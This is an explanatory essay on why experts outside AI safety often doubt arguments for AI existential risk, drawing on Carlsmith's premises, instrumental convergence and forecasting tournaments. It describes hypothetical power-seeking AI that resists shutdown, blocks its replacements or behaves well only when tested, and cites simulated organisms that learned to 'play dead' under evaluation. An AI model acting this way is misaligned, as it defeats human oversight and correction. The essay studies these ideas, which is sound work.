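# Why experts in other fields often reject arguments that AI threatens human existence, and how their objections differ from those of effective altruist researchers

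## The argument for existential risk from AI, and who is arguing

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Concern about it predates today's chatbots. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the question, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford until it closed in 2024, in 2005. Many experts in economics, disease, security or AI itself have examined the arguments made by researchers at these institutes and were not persuaded, though some of their colleagues accept them.

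Much of the research developed within or alongside effective altruism, a movement named in 2011. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how to help others as much as possible, and they count everyone's welfare equally, wherever they live. Some extend this to people in the distant future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, on the grounds that future people matter as much as present ones, there may be vastly more of them, and people alive now can affect how their lives go. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, global poverty was the most popular cause among the 813 people who identified as members, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already ranked fourth among their charities.

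Two books helped move AI up the list of priorities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be extremely hard to control. The book sold more than 250,000 copies, according to a case study for REF, the national assessment of British university research. Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism who worked at Bostrom's institute, surveyed existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) and gave each a rough probability. He put the total risk for the coming century at one in six, including about one in ten from AI that pursues unintended goals. A reader who accepted both longtermism and Ord's estimates had a strong reason to put AI first.

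### The seven steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, but critics also work from it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats it as a leading formulation of the argument it disputes. Steps 1 to 6 are based on Carlsmith's premises, and step 7 is a value claim that effective altruists add.

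1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outplans people in fields that confer power, such as science, military strategy, business, hacking or persuasion. The planning is of the ordinary kind: someone who wants to be in New York buys a ticket, checks the departure time and packs early. The system must also understand what power over people would get it. A Go program plans superbly, but its model of the world ends at the edge of the board.

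2. People have strong incentives to build such systems. The incentive can be indirect. If customers want tables, and the only cheap wood happens to burn easily, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wanted that feature.

3. Aligning these systems, which means making them pursue the goals their designers or users intend, is hard. In particular, it is much harder than building systems that merely look good enough to use. An employee who gives a bad presentation is incompetent. One who presents well and steals from the company has a different defect, and a job interview may not reveal it.

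4. Some of the systems that people deploy seek power in harmful ways. (Carlsmith had in mind a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas.) A program that runs an electrical grid and wrongly favours one town over another does harm, but it isn't seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its planning, or blocked the engineers who came to replace it.

5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control. A collapsed bridge stays where it fell, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads. No single machine has to rule the world for this to happen. No single human rules the chimpanzees, and they are still at the mercy of humans.

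6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, even if people survive it. Imagine a family whose lodgers have changed the locks. The family may be warm and well fed, but it no longer decides anything about the house and never will again.

7. Preventing all this deserves priority over other uses of money and talent. Most houses never burn down, and their owners insure them anyway. An owner with a leaking roof and very little cash has a harder decision.

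Critics have challenged nearly every step. Thorstad cites authors who doubt that step 1 is technically feasible. He also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several things "disempowerment" might mean and argues that many of them fall well short of the catastrophe in step 6. An obvious objection to steps 3 and 4 is that nobody would deploy a dangerous AI because it wouldn't sell, just as nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats. Carlsmith takes this seriously. He replies that the market will weed out systems that misbehave openly, so he worries more about those that behave well enough to sell and show their faults only later, or only once they have more influence.

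### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Steps 3 and 4 rely on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2008, working from economists' model of a rational agent. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) retells it, he expected almost any efficient goal-directed system to improve its own efficiency, guard its goal against changes, gather resources and avoid shutdown, without anyone programming these drives in. A disabled system can make no further progress towards its goal, or, as the AI scientist Stuart Russell puts it in a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The paper adds that a coffee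 robot needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, so the worry concerns systems with broad goals and long time horizons.

Bostrom later paired this with what he named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. A program whose goal is to lose at chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, but it won't adopt winning as its goal. Carlsmith doubts for this reason that intelligent machines will discover good values on their own.

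A small demonstration of convergence comes from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. In one version, the hiders locked down every block and ramp before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith, who cites the experiment, concedes that the environment was very simple and that the experimenters had not tried to discourage the agents from taking control of objects.

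But people are also intelligent planners, and most show no interest in world domination. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection, citing women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replies that what people pursue depends partly on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, people show restraint partly because power is hard for them to get, and it would be easier to get for a far more capable machine.

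Thorstad thinks that defenders of the idea conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point where humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument requires an AI that cares so little about such things that it would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power.

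Mathematical work has not closed this gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that works, very roughly, by counting. Suppose that shutting an AI down leads to one final state, while leaving it on can lead to many. If we assign each state a value and then shuffle the values among the states, the best state is one of the many under most shuffles, so in this sense "most" sets of values favour staying on.

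Thorstad objects that we learn little about any particular agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He also describes a trick called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go in and stay there. Either that is true and the danger has an easy remedy, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

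This seems a good objection to the theorem. It weakens the informal case less, because that case rests on what a competent planner with a bad goal would notice about its situation. But results for the informal case are also mixed. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping options open, but would not say that an agent is more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

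*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises another objection, that arguments for instrumental convergence assume a machine with one overriding goal, whereas people pursue conflicting aims in different situations and language models can give answers to different prompts that seem inconsistent. Carlsmith had tried to avoid this assumption by defining planning so that a system's objectives need not be simple or constant and the system need not plan all the time. It is less clear whether instrumental convergence still holds with such a loose notion of a goal, and he names this part of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

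Researchers also disagree about how much existing models bear on the question. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which he acknowledged was far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people want. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do, since a capable system with bad goals would have good reason to give reassuring answers in a test. Carlsmith mentions a primitive precedent, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the ones that replicated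 faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" in it.

Not all concern about AI depends on power-seeking machines. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has listed ten arguments for existential risk, and the seven steps correspond to only one of them. Another is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands, and a third is that AI will empower people whose preferred future the rest of humanity would find catastrophic. AI Impacts also lists counterarguments. For instance, it answers the claim that a more intelligent "species" must come to dominate by noting that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. A critic can therefore refute step 4 without ruling out other routes to disaster, but a defender who falls back on those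 routes needs a separate argument for each.

### Who is arguing

A risk researcher is someone who studies existential risk from AI, usually with ties to effective altruism through funding, employer or community. Carlsmith is one, and he acknowledges that this may affect his judgement. He writes that the people he talks to most about these issues, who are also his friends and colleagues, are "heavily selected for being concerned about them".

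An outside expert is a recognised expert in AI or another field who does not specialise in existential risk. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts, who counts as neither a risk researcher nor an expert in the field at issue.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, counts as an outside expert here because skill at building them settles at most part of the argument. That skill is relevant to step 1 and to some extent step 3, but step 5 depends on things like institutions, military force and how governments respond to accidents. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have argued that the human appetite for power is a product of evolution that machines need not share. Geoffrey Hinton, who made his name in the same field as LeCun, has expressed serious concern about existential risk.

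The groups overlap somewhat. Russell has spent his career in AI and has also written a book about keeping it under control, so he fits more than one group. An economist can accept a grant from an effective altruist foundation, and a risk researcher can hold a doctorate in biology. None of the groups is undisputedly the experts on this question, either. AI Impacts names AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk and relevant social scientists as the people best placed to judge, but also gives the counterargument that most of these groups have not demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have done so for speculative events more than five years away.

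### What a critic may be rejecting

Someone unconvinced by the case may object to researchers' estimate of the probability, how they reached it, or the priority they give the risk because of it.

A critic of the probability accepts the method of estimating how likely each premise is, but arrives at a smaller number. She might think, for example, that step 5 fails because societies correct course after accidents. Carlsmith doesn't regard step 5 as certain either. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that humanity has so far refrained from cloning people. His own doubts are mostly about probability too. In 2021 he assigned each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5 percent, which he later raised to above 10 percent.

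Critics of this method deny that it can yield knowledge. Carlsmith acknowledges that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises having already come true, that extra premises tend to lower the final figure, and that the conclusion might hold even if one of the premises is false. He is sympathetic to scepticism about forecasts decades ahead, but thinks that people who care about the future end up betting on it through their actions, with or without explicit numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's more modest defence of his own estimates, which is that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". That is unlikely to satisfy critics of the method, who think nobody knows even the order of magnitude.

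How much priority the risk deserves is a separate question from how likely it is. In *The Precipice*, Ord argued that even a reader who put the risk from AI at one in a hundred, well below his own estimate, should regard it as a key global priority. Longtermism makes this easier to accept but may not be needed, since a one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eighty million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A critic can accept the one percent figure and still reject the priority, because she doubts that anybody knows how to reduce the risk or because malaria nets save lives with far more certainty. Some philosophers also deny that creating additional people makes the world better, which removes much of the extra weight that longtermists give to extinction. Thorstad argues that if the leading arguments for AI risk are weak, work on poverty, global health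 and climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

These objections are easy to confuse, especially when a questionnaire asks for a single figure. A virologist who believes the question has no answer may write 0.1 percent because the form requires a number, and a colleague who worked through the steps and found step 5 implausible may write the same figure.

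## What each group forecasts

The most thorough attempt to collect such figures and the reasons for them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers hoped the two groups would reach similar answers by drawing on the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

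Forecasting tournaments ordinarily reward people for being right, which is difficult when a question closes in 2100 and humans could be extinct by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described this problem a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. To get around it, the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar explains in a summary of the AI results written with the Institute. On questions that ran past 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were. Some evidence suggests that people who do this well are also better at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether that extends to the year 2100. Participants could also win prizes for well-argued written rationales.

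The tournament had four stages. Participants worked alone first and then in teams, and the superforecasters and experts began to argue with each other only after months of work.

### Who counted as an expert

Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The other 15 were risk researchers who studied long-run threats to humanity in general.

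Many of the experts also had ties to effective altruism or to work on existential risk. The organisers had contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and then screened hundreds of applicants for expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11 percent of the superforecasters. The organisers warned that people who signed up might not represent their fields.

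It is also unclear how much some of the AI specialists knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say their sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained for the later debates were presumably more committed.

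### Two thresholds

The tournament asked about two outcomes, catastrophe and extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. By his figures, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades.

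Neither threshold covers the case in step 6 where people survive but permanently lose control. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader, and his estimates run to 2120, so his one in ten for AI isn't directly comparable with these medians for disasters caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
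| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The median AI specialist thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. For extinction by 2030, the ratio was 200 to 1, although both probabilities were tiny.

Hadshar gives medians for these two groups but not for the 15 risk researchers or the 33 specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and climate. The omission of the 33 matters because they are the closest thing in the tournament to a panel of outside experts on AI risk. The well-known 3 percent figure comes from people who work on AI, some of whom have ties to effective altruism, and the 0.38 percent figure comes from people who are good at forecasting. We can't infer from these figures what a virologist or an arms-control specialist thought.

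Superforecasters were dismissive of other risks as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For catastrophe, their estimates were 20 and 9 percent. The groups mostly agreed where there were good records, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

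Even so, the superforecasters thought AI was much more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, though less likely to cause a catastrophe. They put the nuclear risk at 0.074 percent for extinction and 4 percent for catastrophe. Alexander's explanation is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands, whereas an AI could go looking for any survivors.

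Forecasters who gave AI catastrophe a low probability still made preventing it a high priority. The organisers asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only after the tournament, when they imagined dividing $50 billion among these risks in a world that spent nothing on any of them. Hadshar suggests they may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that extra money was needed more for AI. So a forecaster can be sceptical about steps 4 and 5 and still accept something like step 7. This is only a limited version of step 7, because the forecasters compared AI with other catastrophes and not with causes such as malaria nets.

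### How far people in the same group disagreed

A median is the middle answer, so half of the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent or less, and some gave far less. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses the forecasts of all 163 participants who answered the question about AI and extinction, and expresses them as yearly risks. Converted to risks over the whole period to 2100, the answers above zero range from about one in a hundred billion to about 92 percent. Without the lowest and highest 5 percent of answers, the range is still about one in a million to 37 percent. Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters.

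The AI specialists disagreed with one another too. Apart from two much lower answers, their forecasts were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 3 percent risk attributed to "AI experts" therefore summarizes the forecasts of a group in which some thought extinction very unlikely and others expected it.

The answers vary so widely that the choice of average makes a large difference. A few very high answers raise the mean of all the nonzero yearly risks to about nine times the median.

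Wording can matter even more. The organisers also asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people were asked for a percentage, but one in 30 million when they were asked for odds and shown some examples of very unlikely events. A member of the Institute's staff expects this effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still matter. A 0.38 percent forecast is hard to interpret if the same person might have answered "one in ten thousand" to a differently worded question.

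### Why few people changed their minds

By the end of the tournament, the participants had exchanged millions of words, but very few had changed their forecasts. ChatGPT came out shortly afterward, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. When the Institute asked some of the forecasters again that May, most kept their old answers.

Superforecasters' doubts about step 1, that AI will become very capable, seem to account for only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent and the median AI specialist's from 2 percent to 6 percent, which narrowed the gap from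 ninefold to sixfold. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because not everyone took part in the survey.

The gap shrank much further when the deadline moved to 2200. On the same assumption about general intelligence, superforecasters gave 3 percent and AI specialists 7 percent. Only 23 AI specialists answered, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio, but some of the disagreement seems to be about how soon a disaster would come.

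The assumption also concerned only human-level AI, which is less capable than the machine in step 1. The tournament had no question about when, or whether, AI would greatly surpass people. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

The teams' written rationales also covered the later steps. Sceptics argued that people would defend themselves, that they would not hand critical systems to an AI because the risk was obvious, and that killing the millions who live in remote places would take a lot of effort for little benefit. More worried forecasters replied that people would hand over critical systems for the sake of efficiency, that an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

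Participants also blamed the format. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, when he wanted to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the latest round of hype, and he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they began to think the problem might be solvable.

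Another participant complained, conversely, that most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism. Others mentioned fatigue, loyalty to their teams and the difficulty of settling anything in a comment thread. But more time on a single topic may not be enough to produce agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 project with 22 participants, the worried side started at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent, and neither moved much.

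### Checking the forecasts against events

If one group had been much better at predicting the next few years, that would be some reason to trust its forecasts for the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than AI specialists. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and AI specialists 8.6 percent. Language models also beat expectations on three standard tests, including one of competition mathematics and one of general academic knowledge. Superforecasters had given the four results an average chance of 9.7 percent, and specialists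 24.6 percent.

But specialists did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when specialists had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by more than superforecasters did. They had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

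Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued.

The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. The Olympiad result is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to distrust their 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk, since most of them already expected general intelligence by 2100 and still thought extinction unlikely.

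The participants with the highest reciprocal scores, who were best at predicting other people's answers, tended to give lower risks themselves, which may lend the sceptics some support. Among AI specialists, the five with scores in the top fifth had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, below that of the superforecasters as a whole, but five people is a very small sample. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their high scores may only reflect familiarity with one another's views.

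The next large batch of questions closes in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and AI specialists gave 9 percent.

### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected more recent forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project it began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Most of the questions are about more ordinary matters than extinction, such as how much of America's electricity AI will use. Because the same people stay on the panel, the Institute can repeat a question and see whether their forecasts have changed. For example, the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their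 AI Timelines* reports on panellists returning to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that they had first answered in the summer of 2025.

LEAP's panel includes many more outside experts than the tournament did. Respondents to its *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

In the ninth round of questions, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as in the tournament as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They considered two scenarios for 2030, one of slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert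 put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 percent and 1 percent.

The Institute's account gives no overall median that combines the scenarios. A panellist who held both median views would presumably put the overall risk between 2 and 10 percent, depending on how likely she thought rapid progress was. That likelihood is also hard to measure with a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented answers to a question about the pace of progress as ordinary probabilities, although the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge that pace. The Institute corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out.

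The account also does not separate economists from computer scientists or think-tank staff. If economists were much less worried than policy researchers, the combined median would not show it.

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's forecast of 10 percent is slightly below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 without that assumption. Recruitment may partly explain the difference, because many of the tournament's experts already worked on existential risk. But the panel did not dismiss the risk, since its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent in the rapid scenario and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

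Panellists on both sides agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected the accidents to frighten governments into action long before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith takes much the same doubt seriously in discussing step 5.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about AI disasters far smaller than human extinction. Participants in the same round estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

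### A lower bar for catastrophe

A study with a looser definition can produce much more alarming numbers. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others replied. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a panel of 272 specialists from 37 countries, including professors, government policymakers, staff of national AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks at banks and other large companies.

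According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The Institute's panel had put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the same period at 1 percent, even if progress was rapid.

Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as a catastrophe. In the MIT study, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage was enough. By Carlsmith's comparison, Hurricane Katrina would qualify. A harm that kills nobody, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, would also qualify. An expert could therefore give inequality and unemployment, one of the 24 risks, a high chance of catastrophe without expecting it to kill anyone.

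Two other choices may have raised the figures. The study reports means, and a few very high answers can pull a mean well above the median, as they did in the tournament. The experts also assumed that nobody would take further measures against AI risks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective measures instead, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent, but only five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

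A government could reasonably care about this study's threshold, though the study is not evidence that experts expect human extinction. MIT points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. An expert can support strict rules for AI developers on those grounds while still thinking the seven steps are mistaken.

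## Whether hearing the arguments changes experts' minds

Many risk researchers think capable people reject the seven steps because they haven't read about them. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes that many commentators seem completely unaware of the main books, researchers and arguments, and that they have no excuse. He also doesn't think that building AI makes someone an authority on its dangers, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits.

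Besides ignorance, he mentions exposure to only the weaker arguments, the money developers would lose if governments regulated AI, and ordinary biases such as optimism. Ignorance is the easiest of these causes to test, because if sceptics mainly lack information, they should become more worried once they have it.

Yampolskiy himself quotes some evidence against this. In 2009 a panel of AI experts met to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent computers. The panellists reviewed earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and came away sceptical that this or any large-scale loss of control would happen. Much less had been written by then, five years before *Superintelligence*, so the panel shows only that people can read some of the arguments and still disagree.

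### What sceptics know

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for a link between knowledge and worry. He ran the survey during a fellowship in Cambridge for people entering AI safety, and the fellowship paid for it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from his fellowship.

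The experts reported how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. He calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the opposing view, AI as an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

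These clusters of opinions don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. Of those surveyed, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but the publicity excessive could consistently hold both views.

Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that this is the share who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.

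Just over half of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. So at least 30 percent of the experts accepted something like the idea without knowing the term "instrumental convergence" well.

Experts who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

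Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. His correlations can't establish this, because people choose what to read. Someone who already fears AI has a good reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety, and someone who finds the idea silly probably won't read much about it. Experts who know the vocabulary could therefore be more worried than those who don't, even if teaching it to the others would change few minds.

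Career choice makes the problem worse, since people who work on AI safety usually know its terms and took the job partly because they were worried. The average answers Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Seven very worried people who know every term could produce much of such a weak correlation.

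The most concerned experts in the survey were slightly less familiar with machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could equally conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Some participants in the 2022 tournament said much the same. The sceptic's evidence is of the same kind as Field's and has the same weakness.

To separate learning from self-selection, a researcher has to assign what each expert reads. Field also did this on a small scale, randomly giving each expert one of four short passages: an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. He then asked again for their views on the nine statements.

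The experts became very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage if they split evenly. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in groups of that size, and a five-minute passage is no substitute for the literature Yampolskiy has in mind. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need information.

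Some of the written comments suggest why the passages failed. One expert complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and noted that if Moore's law continued long enough, transistors would become smaller than the smallest length in physics. This expert understood the argument well enough to identify the inference they rejected. Further reading that addressed that inference might have helped, but a definition of instrumental convergence would not have.

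### Objections in conversation

Field took the nine statements in his survey from interviews that Vael Gates held with about 100 AI researchers in 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the researchers what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and rewrote the top nine as statements.

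Several of the objections concern step 1 or its timing, such as whether existing methods can produce a general intelligence at all, or whether it is too far away to worry about. Others concern steps 4 and 5, such as that an AI might be a tool with no drives of its own, or that its owners might switch it off. Almost all of these appear in Yampolskiy's catalogue of sceptical arguments, and he thinks the literature has good answers to them. But Gates's interviewees raised them in reply to the case for risk, so at least some researchers keep their objections after hearing it. We can't tell from the list of objections how many interviewees left the conversation more worried than before.

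Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by and for their peers to more philosophical work. Field's experts likewise rated the passage by Russell, a fellow AI scientist, highest. This supports a weaker version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which sceptics have heard the case but from people they don't trust or in a form they don't respect. Ratings aren't enough to establish it, though, because even Russell's passage didn't measurably change what people believed.

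Some audiences do change their views after hearing the arguments once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard followed by a conversation that presented both sides. The audience's median estimate of the chance of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

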